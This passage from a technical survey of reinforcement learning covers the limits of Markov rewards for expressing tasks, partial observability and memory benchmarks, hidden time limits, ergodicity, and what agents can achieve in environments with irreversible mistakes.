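2. For each acceptable policy and each neighbour, compute the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state.
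3. Multiply these numbers by the unknown rewards and add them up. This gives each policy's value as a linear formula.
4. Require all acceptable policies to have equal values and every neighbour to be worse by at least ε. Then use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to make ε as large as possible.

If ε is positive, the algorithm returns the rewards. Checking the neighbours is enough because any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time without ever lowering its value. Such a sequence of changes from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through a neighbour, and all neighbours are worse than the acceptable policies.

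For the robot, the neighbours are LL and RR. The constraints are V(LL) + ε ≤ V(LR), V(RR) + ε ≤ V(LR) and V(LR) = V(RL). Adding the two inequalities and using the equation for the four values gives 2ε ≤ 0, so no suitable reward exists.

The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the designer must know the transition probabilities and list the acceptable policies. The rewards must also be free to take any value. If they can only be 0 or 1, deciding whether a reward can produce a given ordering of policies is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases. A task that has a suitable reward in each of two environments may have no single reward that works in both.

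Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are weak evidence about real tasks, since a designer's acceptable policies usually have something in common.

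In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid containing a goal and a fire, and slipped sideways 35% of the time. Two very cautious policies were acceptable. Over 50 runs, Q-learning quickly learned one of them when it used the algorithm's reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned policies slightly different from the acceptable ones.

### Several objectives and vector rewards

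Skalse and Abate define a task as a ranking of all policies. They prove that, in a given environment with a fixed discount factor, a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several expected returns only if that ranking orders policies by a weighted sum of those returns. Except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximising the lowest return, maximising the number of returns that reach a threshold, or giving one objective absolute priority over another.

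For example, a single Markov reward cannot express the goal of maximising the lowest of several expected returns. Suppose one drone policy delivers 3 units of food and no water, and another delivers 3 units of water and no food. The lowest expected amount is 0 under either policy. A policy that flips a coin between them delivers 1.5 units of each in expectation, so this goal ranks it above both. With a single reward, the coin flip's expected return is halfway between theirs, so it can never beat both.

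Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit on an expected amount can likewise violate axioms, in this case both independence and continuity. Suppose a robot must deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping expected damage at or below 1. Plan A delivers 5 parcels without damage, and plan B delivers 10 with a damage of 2. Plan A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the robot flips a fair coin to decide whether to follow its plan or stay idle. With plan B, it delivers 5 parcels in expectation and its expected damage is exactly 1, which is within the limit. With plan A, it delivers 2.5 parcels in expectation, so B is now better, which violates independence.

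A vector reward, which gives several numbers at each step, can express more tasks than a scalar reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) counts a policy as acceptable if its expected return reaches a lower bound in every dimension. For the robot with two arms, each use of the right arm can give a reward of (1, −1), with lower bounds of 2 and −8, so the expected discounted number of uses must lie between 2 and 8. In the table, the robot starts in room x and the discount factor is 0.9.

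| Policy | Discounted use of the right arm | Within the bounds? |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 0 | no |
| LR | 4.74 | yes |
| RL | 5.26 | yes |
| RR | 10 | no |

Miura derives general conditions by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected discounted visits to every state and action. A single reward with a lower bound on expected return can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones exactly when no mixture of acceptable policies coincides with a mixture of unacceptable ones. The robot's task fails this condition because an equal mixture of LR and RL has the same expected visits as an equal mixture of LL and RR. A vector reward can separate the policies exactly when no unacceptable policy coincides with a mixture of acceptable ones. For deterministic policies, this holds as long as acceptable and unacceptable policies differ in their visits, and the vector needs no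 more dimensions than there are unacceptable policies.

The bounds still apply only to expected values. A robot that flipped a coin once to choose an arm and then always used that arm would satisfy them, because its expected right-arm use would be 5. Miura notes that tasks of this kind can be seen as violating independence.

### Tasks about what the agent could do

An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" concerns what is possible rather than what happens. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and represent them with a reward that depends on the environment's transition probabilities as well as the current state and action. In any one environment, an ordinary Markov reward can replace this reward. But no single ordinary reward works in every environment unless the dependence on the transition probabilities makes no difference.

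For example, suppose a robot walks through a door that locks behind it in one building but not in another. The designer would have to penalise this step only in the first building. Skalse and Abate argue that writing a separate reward for each building defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, since the agent is supposed to learn in environments that its designer does not know in detail. Modal tasks also fall outside Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal, because the robot's history up to that point can be the same in both buildings.

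A task may still be learnable even if no Markov reward can express it. Skalse and Abate list specialised algorithms for many multi-objective and risk-sensitive tasks and for some modal ones, including algorithms that discourage an agent from causing irreversible side effects.

### How the definition of a goal changes the answer

Much of the disagreement about the reward hypothesis comes from different definitions of a goal. For the robot with two arms, the answer is different under each definition in the table.

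| What the designer specifies | Is there a suitable Markov reward? |
|---|---|
| LR is the only optimal policy | yes, reward its choice in each room |
| LR and RL are equally good and better than the rest | no |
| LL, LR and RL are equally good and better than RR | no |
| LL, LR and RL are all better than RR, but may differ | yes, reward the left arm |
| The robot alternates arms, and its state includes the last arm used | yes, reward each switch |

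Under the first definition, the hypothesis is almost trivially true. Skalse and Abate show that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for some Markov reward. Training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so they prefer to require that the reward rank all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones.

In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues also use rankings of policies to compare 17 ways to specify an objective. One way is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking the other can. They found that discounted Markov rewards and average reward can each produce rankings that the other cannot. This is because, as noted earlier, an average can jump when the policy changes slightly, and it ignores differences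 that occur only early in a trajectory. Bowling and colleagues can cover both discounted and average reward with one formula because they let the discount equal 1 and compare running totals.

Subramani and colleagues also found limits to utility functions on trajectories. Such a function cannot express the goal of making an event happen with probability at least 0.5 while being indifferent to how far the probability exceeds 0.5. If trajectories containing the event have higher utility, making the event more likely always increases expected utility. Applying a threshold to the expected utility makes the goal expressible. The researchers suspect that none of the most expressive methods is practical to optimise in general.

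Even with the definitions settled, people can still disagree about whether a reasonable goal can violate independence. Subramani and colleagues raise this question without resolving it. The argument for the axiom is that without it, an agent's choice can depend on events that could have happened but did not. In the parcel example, suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot stays idle or chooses between plans A and B. Before the flip, it should intend to choose B, because the chance of staying idle keeps expected damage within the limit. If the flip then lets it choose, B would break the limit, so it should switch to A.

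That argument is weaker when the other outcomes also occur somewhere. A manager with 100 robots, half of them idle, may care only about the total damage. If the 50 working robots follow plan B, they cause 100 units of damage, an average of 1 per robot across the fleet, and deliver 500 parcels instead of 250.

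## What does assuming a Markov state leave out?

Even when the reward is Markov, an agent may lack the information it needs to act well. Whether an environment is Markov depends on how one describes it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Battleship, in which a player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. The fullest description of the game includes the ships' positions. A second lists every earlier hit and miss, and a third gives only the result of the last shot. The first two are Markov because earlier observations would add nothing to them, but the last shot's result alone is not, because the chance of hitting a ship next also depends on the shots before it.

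Researchers model such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see, with a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. An observation o fails to be Markov when the rest of the history would improve the agent's predictions:

Pr(next observation, reward | o, a) ≠ Pr(next observation, reward | whole history, a)

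An agent can use memory to make up for information missing from its current observation. A recurrent neural network, for example, keeps a summary of the past and updates it at each step with the latest observation.

### Two states that look the same

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how much hidden information can matter in an environment with only two states.

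| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +1 | 2 |
| 1 | B | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | B | +1 | 1 |

An agent that sees the state chooses A in state 1 and B in state 2, and earns 1 at every step. Now suppose that both states look the same. An agent without memory can only choose A with some fixed probability p. In the long run it spends a fraction 1 − p of its time in state 1 and p in state 2, so its average reward is

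(1 − p)(2p − 1) + p(1 − 2p) = −(2p − 1)²

If an agent without memory always takes the same action, p is 0 or 1 and its average reward is −1. Its best option is to flip a fair coin, which gives an average of 0. An agent that remembers its last action can switch actions at every step. If its first action is wrong, it loses 1 and stays where it is, so the other action is right on the next step. From then on it earns 1 at every step, so one bit of memory raises the average from 0 to 1.

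The table also gives the expected discounted return for γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Average reward | Return from the better starting state | Return from the worse starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action every time | −1 | −8 | −10 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch every time | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Choose by the true state | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that algorithms designed for MDPs do not degrade gracefully as a task becomes less Markov, because confusing just two states can reduce the reward an agent earns by an arbitrarily large amount. Multiplying every reward by 1,000, for example, also multiplies this loss by 1,000.

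A score in this environment therefore measures memory as well as control. Without memory, an agent would average no more than 0 even if it had the complete table of rewards and transitions. But Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) note in *Learning Policies with External Memory* that memoryless policies do fairly well in many hidden-state tasks, although finding the best one is NP-hard.

### When Q-learning still finds the right values

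If two states look alike to the agent, Q-learning stores one value per action for both. Singh and colleagues proved that, under a fixed exploration policy, this value reflects how often the agent is in each state, so what the agent learns depends on how it explored.

Suppose the agent in the two-state example explores by choosing A 90% of the time. It then spends 90% of its time in state 2, where B is the right action. The average immediate reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 for A and 0.8 for B. With γ = 0.9, the learned values satisfy

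Q(B) = 0.8 + 0.9 · Q(B) = 8 and Q(A) = −0.8 + 0.9 · 8 = 6.4

The agent concludes that B is better and worth 8. If it then chooses B every time, its actual return is −8 at best. If it had explored mostly with B, it would have concluded that A was better. In an MDP, the exploration policy doesn't affect the final values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

*On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes* (Majeed and Hutter, 2018) gives a condition under which Q-learning finds the right values without a Markov state. Whenever two histories look like the same state to the agent, each action must have the same optimal value after both. The probabilities of the next state and reward may differ. The two-state example fails the condition, because A has an optimal value of 10 in state 1 and 8 in state 2.

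The condition is necessary because one stored number cannot equal two different values. To show that it is sufficient, Majeed and Hutter treat each Q-learning update as a contraction plus random noise. The contraction depends on the history, but under the condition every history's contraction has the same fixed point, so the updates pull the estimates towards the same values whatever order the histories occur in. The proof also assumes that rewards are bounded, that learning rates decrease suitably, and that the agent can reach every visible state from every other under any policy.

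One of their examples has a single action and two visible states, 0 and 1, each of which hides two underlying states. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 4.74 for visible state 0 and 5.26 for visible state 1. The two underlying states behind 0 behave differently:

- The first gives a reward of 0.237 and leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its value is 0.237 + 0.9 × (4.74 + 5.26)/2 = 4.74.
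- The second gives no reward and always leads to 1, so its value is 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74.

The agent cannot predict what comes next from the visible state alone, but it doesn't need to, because the values agree. Q-learning converged to these values in a test averaged over 40 runs. That test had only one action, so it tested value prediction rather than the choice of actions. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another test with two actions, three visible states and infinitely many underlying states.

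In practice, a designer can rarely check the condition, because it concerns optimal values the agent hasn't learned yet. Other results require less but have weaker guarantees. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) gives conditions under which Q-learning converges in a non-Markov environment, and describes the values it converges to. It also cites a proof that Q-learning on a window of recent observations comes close to optimal if the agent's best estimate of the hidden state soon stops depending on its initial guess. The two-state example shows why convergence alone is not enough, since the agent that explored mostly with A converged to the wrong action.

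### Time limits the agent cannot see

Researchers usually stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. If the agent cannot tell how many steps remain, this limit makes a Markov task non-Markov, because the same observation can be followed by many more rewards or by none. At the fork described earlier, for example, an agent can switch loops at the right moment only if it knows when the episode will end.

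*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler example. At each step the agent can wait, which gives a reward of 0, or jump, which gives a reward of 1 but leads to a trap where every later step gives −1. With a limit of ten steps, the best plan is to wait nine times and then jump, for a total of 1. An agent with no clock and no memory should never jump, since jumping at the first step would total −8.

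A hidden limit can also distort the values an agent learns. Pardo and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and an episode lasts three steps from a random starting cell. The standard agent treats the time limit as a real ending that strikes at random. For a cell that isn't next to a goal, its learned value is

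v = ⅔ · (−1 + 0.99 · v′) + ⅓ · (−1)

where v′ is the value of the best neighbouring cell. A cell next to the larger goal has a value of 49. The formula then gives 31.3 for a cell two moves away, 19.7 for three moves and 12.0 for four. But an agent four moves away cannot reach the goal in three steps, so it should stay put and earn 0. The standard agent sets off anyway and pays for each move.

The fix depends on the purpose of the time limit. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should observe the time remaining. If the limit only serves to restart training from varied positions, the algorithm should treat it as an interruption and add the discounted estimated value of the last state, as if the episode had continued. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping.

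| Agent | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| Standard | Head for the nearest goal, even without enough time |
| Observes the time remaining | Head for the nearest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| Treats the limit as an interruption | Head for the more rewarding goal |

Pardo and colleagues then compared PPO with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks, using ten random seeds. Including the remaining time improved performance on several tasks. Standard PPO often performed as well at first but then levelled off, because agents reach the time limit more often as they improve. Without discounting, standard PPO often became drastically worse, because rewards beyond the limit then count in full.

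In an experiment with Hopper, the agent that knew the time learned to throw itself forward just before the 300-step limit. This is right if the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, but the robot would fall if the episode went on. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The first agent would do better over 300 steps and the second over a longer run.

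Mishandled time limits can also make an algorithm look worse than it is. An earlier study found that experience replay, in which an agent relearns from stored transitions, could do serious harm if the store was too large. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result on one of the study's grids. When they treated the time limit as an interruption, the size of the store made almost no difference.

Many agents still do reasonably well without a clock. The time limit may be too long to matter, as in many Atari games, or the observations may indicate roughly how much time has passed, such as by showing how far the robot has travelled. Time limits also help in training, because algorithms tend to do worse without resets. This is a reason to keep the resets but not treat them as the end of the task.

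### Benchmarks that test memory

The T-Maze is a simple memory test. The agent observes at the start of a corridor whether the reward at the far end is up or down, and must remember this until it gets there. In Tao and colleagues' version, the correct turn gives a reward of 4 and the wrong one gives −0.1. Without discounting, an agent that remembers earns 4, and one that guesses averages 1.95.

In more complicated tasks, hiding information does not guarantee that the score measures memory. Tao and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots with either the positions or the velocities of the joints hidden. In several cases, a recurrent network with partial information outperformed a memoryless network with full information. This happened for both Ant and Walker, a two-legged robot, when the recurrent network received only positions. The recurrent network must have had some advantage besides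 recovering the hidden information, such as being easier to train on the task.

Tao and colleagues therefore recommend tasks in which giving the same kind of agent more information clearly improves its score. They call such tasks memory improvable and collected some in a benchmark called POBAX. One is a Battleship game on a ten-by-ten grid, where each shot gives a reward of -1, sinking all four ships gives 100, and the agent sees only whether its last shot hit. Over 30 seeds, all three memory-based algorithms they tested on POBAX did better than an agent without memory and worse than one with more information, so memory probably produced the gains.

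Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built pairs of games that differ only in what the agent can see. They trained agents with seven kinds of memory on every game, using five seeds, and compared them on two measures:

- observability gap = return with full information − return with hidden information, for the same agent
- memory bias = return with memory − return without memory, both with full information

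Two of the memory designs, a Gated Delta Net and a simplified recurrent unit called MinGRU, had almost the same average return on the games with hidden information, 0.469 and 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. With full information, the Gated Delta Net scored about 0.09 lower. A benchmark of only fully observed games would therefore rank MinGRU clearly ahead, though its lead nearly disappears when information is hidden.

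The average memory bias was negative for every design, so an agent without memory would beat all seven on the fully observed games. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because the trained agents' value estimates depended on screens from much earlier in the episode, even though only the current screen matters in a fully observed game. Adding noise to a single past screen could change an agent's choices long afterwards. Wang and colleagues have not shown that this dependence causes the lower scores.

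*Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev et al., 2025) presents 32 simulated tabletop robot tasks that require memory. In one, the robot sees a coloured cube for five steps. The cube then disappears for five steps, and the robot must pick the same colour from three, five or nine cubes. With full information, including the correct colour, PPO without memory solved all 32 tasks. When the agents had only camera images and joint positions, PPO with a recurrent network did better than PPO without one on the three-colour version, but both had success rates near zero with five or nine colours.

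The same benchmark tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Each model learned from 250 demonstrations per task. The table gives success rates over 100 test episodes, with standard errors of up to 6 percentage points. The last row gives the success rate a robot would have if it always reached a cube but chose which one at random.

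| Model | 3 colours | 5 colours | 9 colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, planning 8 actions at a time | 59% | 16% | 6% |
| Octo | 45% | 17% | 11% |
| π₀ | 35% | 22% | 15% |
| SpatialVLA | 27% | 17% | 11% |
| OpenVLA, planning 4 actions at a time | 21% | 9% | 8% |
| Random choice | 33% | 20% | 11% |

OpenVLA, when predicting eight actions at a time, ranks first with three colours and last with nine. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that a model that plans many actions at once can commit to a movement while the clue is still fresh, which reduces the need for memory. The model's 59% may therefore be a poor measure of how well it remembers. With five or nine colours, no model did much better than random choice.

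These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the numbers may not hold for newer ones. Cherepanov and colleagues also tested a later model, π₀.₅, on a physical robot. It performed well when everything needed for the task was in view, but much worse when an object was out of sight for a while and the task depended on earlier observations.

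## What does an ergodic environment guarantee, and what changes when mistakes are permanent?

An agent can use memory to fill in information missing from its current observation, but it may still be unable to undo a mistake. For example, a robot that falls down a stairwell may be unable to climb out, even if it remembers exactly how it fell. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes such cases by assuming that the environment is ergodic, which means roughly that no mistake is permanent.

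### Kinds of Markov chain and MDP

Under a fixed policy, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. A chain is irreducible if it can get from any state to any other. It is aperiodic if its possible return times to each state are not all multiples of some number greater than one. A robot that switches between two rooms at every step can return to a room only after an even number of steps, so its chain is irreducible but has a period of two. Any chance of staying put in one of the rooms makes the chain aperiodic. An ergodic chain is both irreducible and aperiodic.

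A chain that is not irreducible may have transient states, which it eventually leaves for good, and recurrent sets, which it never leaves once inside. An absorbing state is a recurrent set with one member.

MDPs are classified by how their policies move between states. In an ergodic MDP, every fixed policy eventually enters the same recurrent set of states, whatever the starting state. Under the strict definition, that set contains every state, and an MDP that allows transient states is usually called unichain. In a communicating MDP, every state can be reached from every other under some policy. In a multichain MDP, at least one policy has two or more recurrent sets.

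| Environment | One recurrent set under every policy? | A way back from every state? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, where every action may move the agent or leave it in place | yes, both rooms | yes | ergodic |
| A loading bay that leads to a workshop, with no way back | yes, the workshop | no | unichain |
| Two rooms, where the agent decides whether to stay or move | no, "always stay" has two | yes | communicating and multichain |
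| A robot that can take a safe or a dangerous route, and a wreck that remains a wreck | no, "always safe" has two | no | multichain |

Authors use "ergodic" for different rows of this table. Baumann and colleagues take their definition from Martin Puterman's textbook and require a single recurrent set under every policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following a suitable policy. This definition also covers the two rooms where the agent may stay forever.

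*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) quotes a performance guarantee for "ergodic MDPs", while *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) notes that guarantees of this type do not need ergodicity. These claims are compatible because the guarantee depends on how long the agent needs to travel between states. There must be a way back from every state, but not every policy has to take it.

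### What ergodicity makes possible

Suppose a machine earns a reward of 3 per step while it runs and nothing while it is jammed. At each step, a running machine jams with probability 0.2 and a jammed one clears with probability 0.4. Over many steps, it runs two thirds of the time, because jams and repairs then balance (2/3 × 0.2 = 1/3 × 0.4), and its average reward is 2. The starting state's effect on the probability of running is multiplied by 0.4 at each step. After five steps, the machine is running with probability 0.670 if it started running and 0.660 if it started jammed.

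An evaluator can therefore measure this policy in one sufficiently long run from any starting state. One run is not enough for an agent that always stays in its room if one room gives a reward of 3 per step and the other gives none, because the run measures only the reward in the room where the agent started.

Averaging over starting states may not help either. Baumann and colleagues imagine deploying a robot in either a small town or a big city, with no road between them. Suppose one policy earns 10 per step in the town and 0 in the city, a second earns 0 and 10, and a third earns 6 in both. If the two places are equally likely, the third policy has the highest expected reward, but it is not the best in either place. A robot that can tell where it is should use the first policy in the town and the second in the city.

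The possibility of repairing mistakes allows guarantees about learning. Regret is the difference between the rewards an optimal policy would have earned and those the agent received while learning. In the guarantee that Leike quotes, regret after t steps grows no faster than about

d · S · √(A · t)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and d, the diameter, is the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. With d = 10, S = 20 and A = 4, the formula gives 400√t. The loss per step is then 400/√t, which falls below 0.1 after 16 million steps. If even one state has no way back, d is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

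Most purposes don't require strict ergodicity. Baumann and colleagues point out that some bad policies may have several recurrent sets without doing harm. It is enough for the optimal policy to be unique and to settle into one recurrent set that the agent can reach from every other state. Even this weaker condition fails if a robot can be destroyed, because it cannot recover from that state.

### The delivery robot

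Baumann and colleagues describe a robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, so a successful delivery nets 90 points, but the route passes through a crowd where somebody destroys the robot on 1% of trips. The safe route takes 20 steps and nets 80 points. If a destroyed robot earns nothing on its last trip, the direct route has an expected reward of 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points per trip and takes half as many steps.

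The table compares the two routes over different lengths of service.

| Length of service | Direct-route robots still working | Expected total, direct | Expected total, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 98% | 177 | 80 |
| 1,000 steps | 37% | 5,649 | 4,000 |
| 1,900 steps | 15% | 7,590 | 7,600 |
| 5,000 steps | 0.7% | 8,851 | 20,000 |

A robot on the direct route makes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, so its expected total reward never exceeds 8,910, however long the service lasts. Its long-run average reward is 0 per step, while the safe route averages 4.

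The error comes from using the average per trip, which leaves out the trips a destroyed robot will never make. Taking an expected value does not cause it, because the expected total also favours the safe route once the service is long enough.

If the robot's retirement date is known, the best policy is to take the safe route until roughly 800 steps remain and then switch to the direct one, because by then the robot has little future income to lose.

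Discounting has an effect similar to early retirement. If payment arrives on delivery, the discounted returns are

direct: 89.1γ¹⁰ / (1 − 0.99γ¹⁰)  safe: 80γ²⁰ / (1 − γ²⁰)

| Discount factor | Direct | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 770 | 359 |
| 0.999 | 4,443 | 3,958 |
| 0.9999 | 8,100 | 39,958 |

The direct route is better for all discount factors below about 0.9992, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 1,240 steps. The usual discount factor of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, or ten direct trips, which the robot has a 90% chance of surviving. An agent trained with γ = 0.99 will therefore choose the direct route even if it knows the exact danger, so this is the wrong objective if the designer wants the robot to last for years.

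### How resets hide permanent mistakes

Experimenters usually return the agent to a starting state after each episode. This adds a transition from a wrecked robot back to a working one, which the real environment may not have. If each trip is an episode, the direct route scores 89.1 and the safe route 80, but the results don't show that the direct route destroys one robot per hundred trips.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the price of a new robot. Suppose the operator immediately replaces a destroyed robot for c points. The direct route then earns 8.91 − 0.001c points per step, which is more than the safe route's 4 if c is below 4,910. In that case, the direct route is better and episodes model the situation well. An experimenter who resets the agent without deducting points implicitly sets c to zero. If a benchmark also reported how many resets each agent needed because of damage, readers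 could apply their own value of c.

Episode length also matters, as it did at the fork. If a wreck lasts until the episode ends, the direct route is better in episodes of 1,000 steps but worse in episodes of 5,000.

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) argue that four habits do not suit agents meant to keep learning indefinitely: using episodic benchmarks, modelling the environment as an MDP, treating a finished policy as the goal of learning, and measuring success by the expected sum of rewards. They propose describing the agent and environment through the whole history of their interaction, and evaluating the agent by a form of regret based on deviations from its own behaviour. Their proposal changes the theory, but anyone designing a test without resets still has to specify what happens to an agent that breaks.

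### Tests that do not offer a second chance

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object to ergodic environments in a general intelligence test. They regard ergodicity as a strong limitation because many real environments offer no second chance. They also expect ergodicity to change what the test measures, because agents that can always recover have less reason to think before acting, and the environments are probably easier to learn.

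Fatal traps waste testing time because once an agent is destroyed, its actions no longer affect its reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments to be reward-sensitive. A deterministic environment is reward-sensitive for a given n if, after any sequence of actions, the agent can continue with either of two action sequences that have the same length, at most n steps, but different total rewards.

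For example, suppose the agent enters a room where the best available reward is 0.1 per step instead of 1, and the door locks behind it. The environment is not ergodic, but it is reward-sensitive if the agent can still earn either 0 or 0.1 in the room. The delivery robot's environment is not reward-sensitive, because a wrecked robot earns 0 forever. Many board games aren't either, because a player can reach a position that is lost whatever happens next. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest making these games reward-sensitive by scoring their length, so that losing in 45 moves is better than losing in 25.

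The condition allows irreversible mistakes in the test but excludes total ones. This is reasonable for a test meant to distinguish between agents in limited time. It would be a poor choice for checking whether an agent avoids destruction, since no environment in the test would allow destruction to happen.

### What an agent can hope to achieve when traps exist

In an unknown environment with traps, no agent is guaranteed to do as well as the best policy from the start, because its first exploratory action may lead into a trap. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies a more modest goal. Let V*(h) be the highest discounted value available after history h, and V(h) the value of the agent's policy, both normalised so that they do not shrink with time.

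- Strong asymptotic optimality: V*(h) − V(h) approaches 0 as the history grows.
- Weak asymptotic optimality: the average of V*(h) − V(h) over all steps so far approaches 0.

An agent must achieve this in every environment of a given class. Lattimore and Hutter consider all deterministic environments that a computer program could simulate, without assuming that they are Markov or ergodic.

Both definitions compare the agent's policy with the best policy from its current situation. A destroyed delivery robot therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could earn more from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and regard it as unavoidable for learning in non-ergodic environments.

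Asymptotic optimality is a forgiving standard, but its strong form is provably unattainable under any computable discount. Suppose the action "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop taking "down" many times in a row. A second environment could look identical until that point, then pay 1 forever to any agent that takes "down" enough times in a row. The agent never discovers this and keeps earning at most 1/2, while always going down would be worth at least 3/4.

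A weakly optimal agent may keep exploring occasionally forever, but whether such an agent exists depends on the discount. With an ordinary discount factor, Lattimore and Hutter construct one that starts to explore at step n with probability 1/n and continues for about log n steps. These bursts eventually last longer than the fixed horizon, but the share of time they take up tends to zero. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), the horizon grows with the agent's age, and the agent would repeatedly have to explore from step t to step 2t. This would lose too much reward even on average, so no weakly optimal agent exists.

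No deterministic program can be weakly optimal either. For any such program, one can write an environment that predicts its next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action. The program gets no reward, although a reward of 1 was available at every step.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later introduced an agent, Inq, that achieves the strong version, provided its horizon is bounded. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. This result does not contradict the 2011 theorem, which concerns deterministic policies. Inq decides at random whether to explore, so its probability of exploring can approach zero even though it never stops exploring for good.

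### Why persistent exploration ends badly

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, such as Inq, will with probability 1 either be destroyed or lose the ability to be destroyed. The theorem assumes that no course of action gives near-maximal rewards forever.

The first of the proof's two steps shows that the agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose it has walked into the crowd 50 times and gained nothing. Its experience is still consistent with an environment in which the 51st attempt leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that must be optimal in every computable environment cannot ignore this possibility, and the same holds after the 51st attempt. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being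 bothered that he could never safely find out.

The second step uses the same arithmetic as the delivery robot example. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, it survives n attempts with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. With ε = 0.01, the chance of survival falls below 1% after 459 attempts. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if such opportunities stop arising, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents and opportunities that keep arising with positive frequency.

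"Incapacitated" is a strong word for the second outcome. If the city permanently closes the street where the crowd gathers, the robot can no longer be destroyed there, but it has lost little. Cohen and colleagues accept that the term would not suit a chess program that cannot harm itself. They argue that for a capable agent in the real world, being unable to destroy itself would mean a great loss of freedom. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about the real world, not part of the proof.

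The theorem does not apply to agents that are willing to miss an opportunity. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and two actions. One always pays 1/2. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the change never comes. At the start, trying the second action once has an expected value of

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

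which is more than the 0.5 from never trying. If the agent tries at step 100 and receives 0, it becomes 99% sure that the change will never come. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops exploring for good. If the change comes at step 101, it will earn half of what it could have earned for the rest of its life. In a dangerous environment, the same willingness to stop could keep it alive.

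Environments in which an agent can always recover from its mistakes fall between ergodic environments and deadly ones. Leike proves that in these environments, asymptotic optimality makes regret per step negligible over time, even when the environment is not Markov. The agent in that result uses Thompson sampling, repeatedly drawing one plausible environment at random and acting optimally for it. Without recoverability, asymptotic optimality does not guarantee negligible regret per step, because regret includes what the agent lost by entering a trap and asymptotic optimality does not count that loss.

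### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel restrict exploration directly. Their agent has a home state and beliefs about how the environment works, and an operator may recall it at a random time T. A policy is δ-safe if, after the recall, some return policy would bring the agent home with probability at least δ, averaged over the environments the agent considers possible. For a helicopter learning to fly, this means it can land safely with probability at least δ whenever the experiment ends.

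Safety depends on how often the agent takes a risk, so a list of forbidden states, though simpler, does not work. In one example, the same first action begins both a policy that is safe at level 0.8 and one that is certain to end in a trap.

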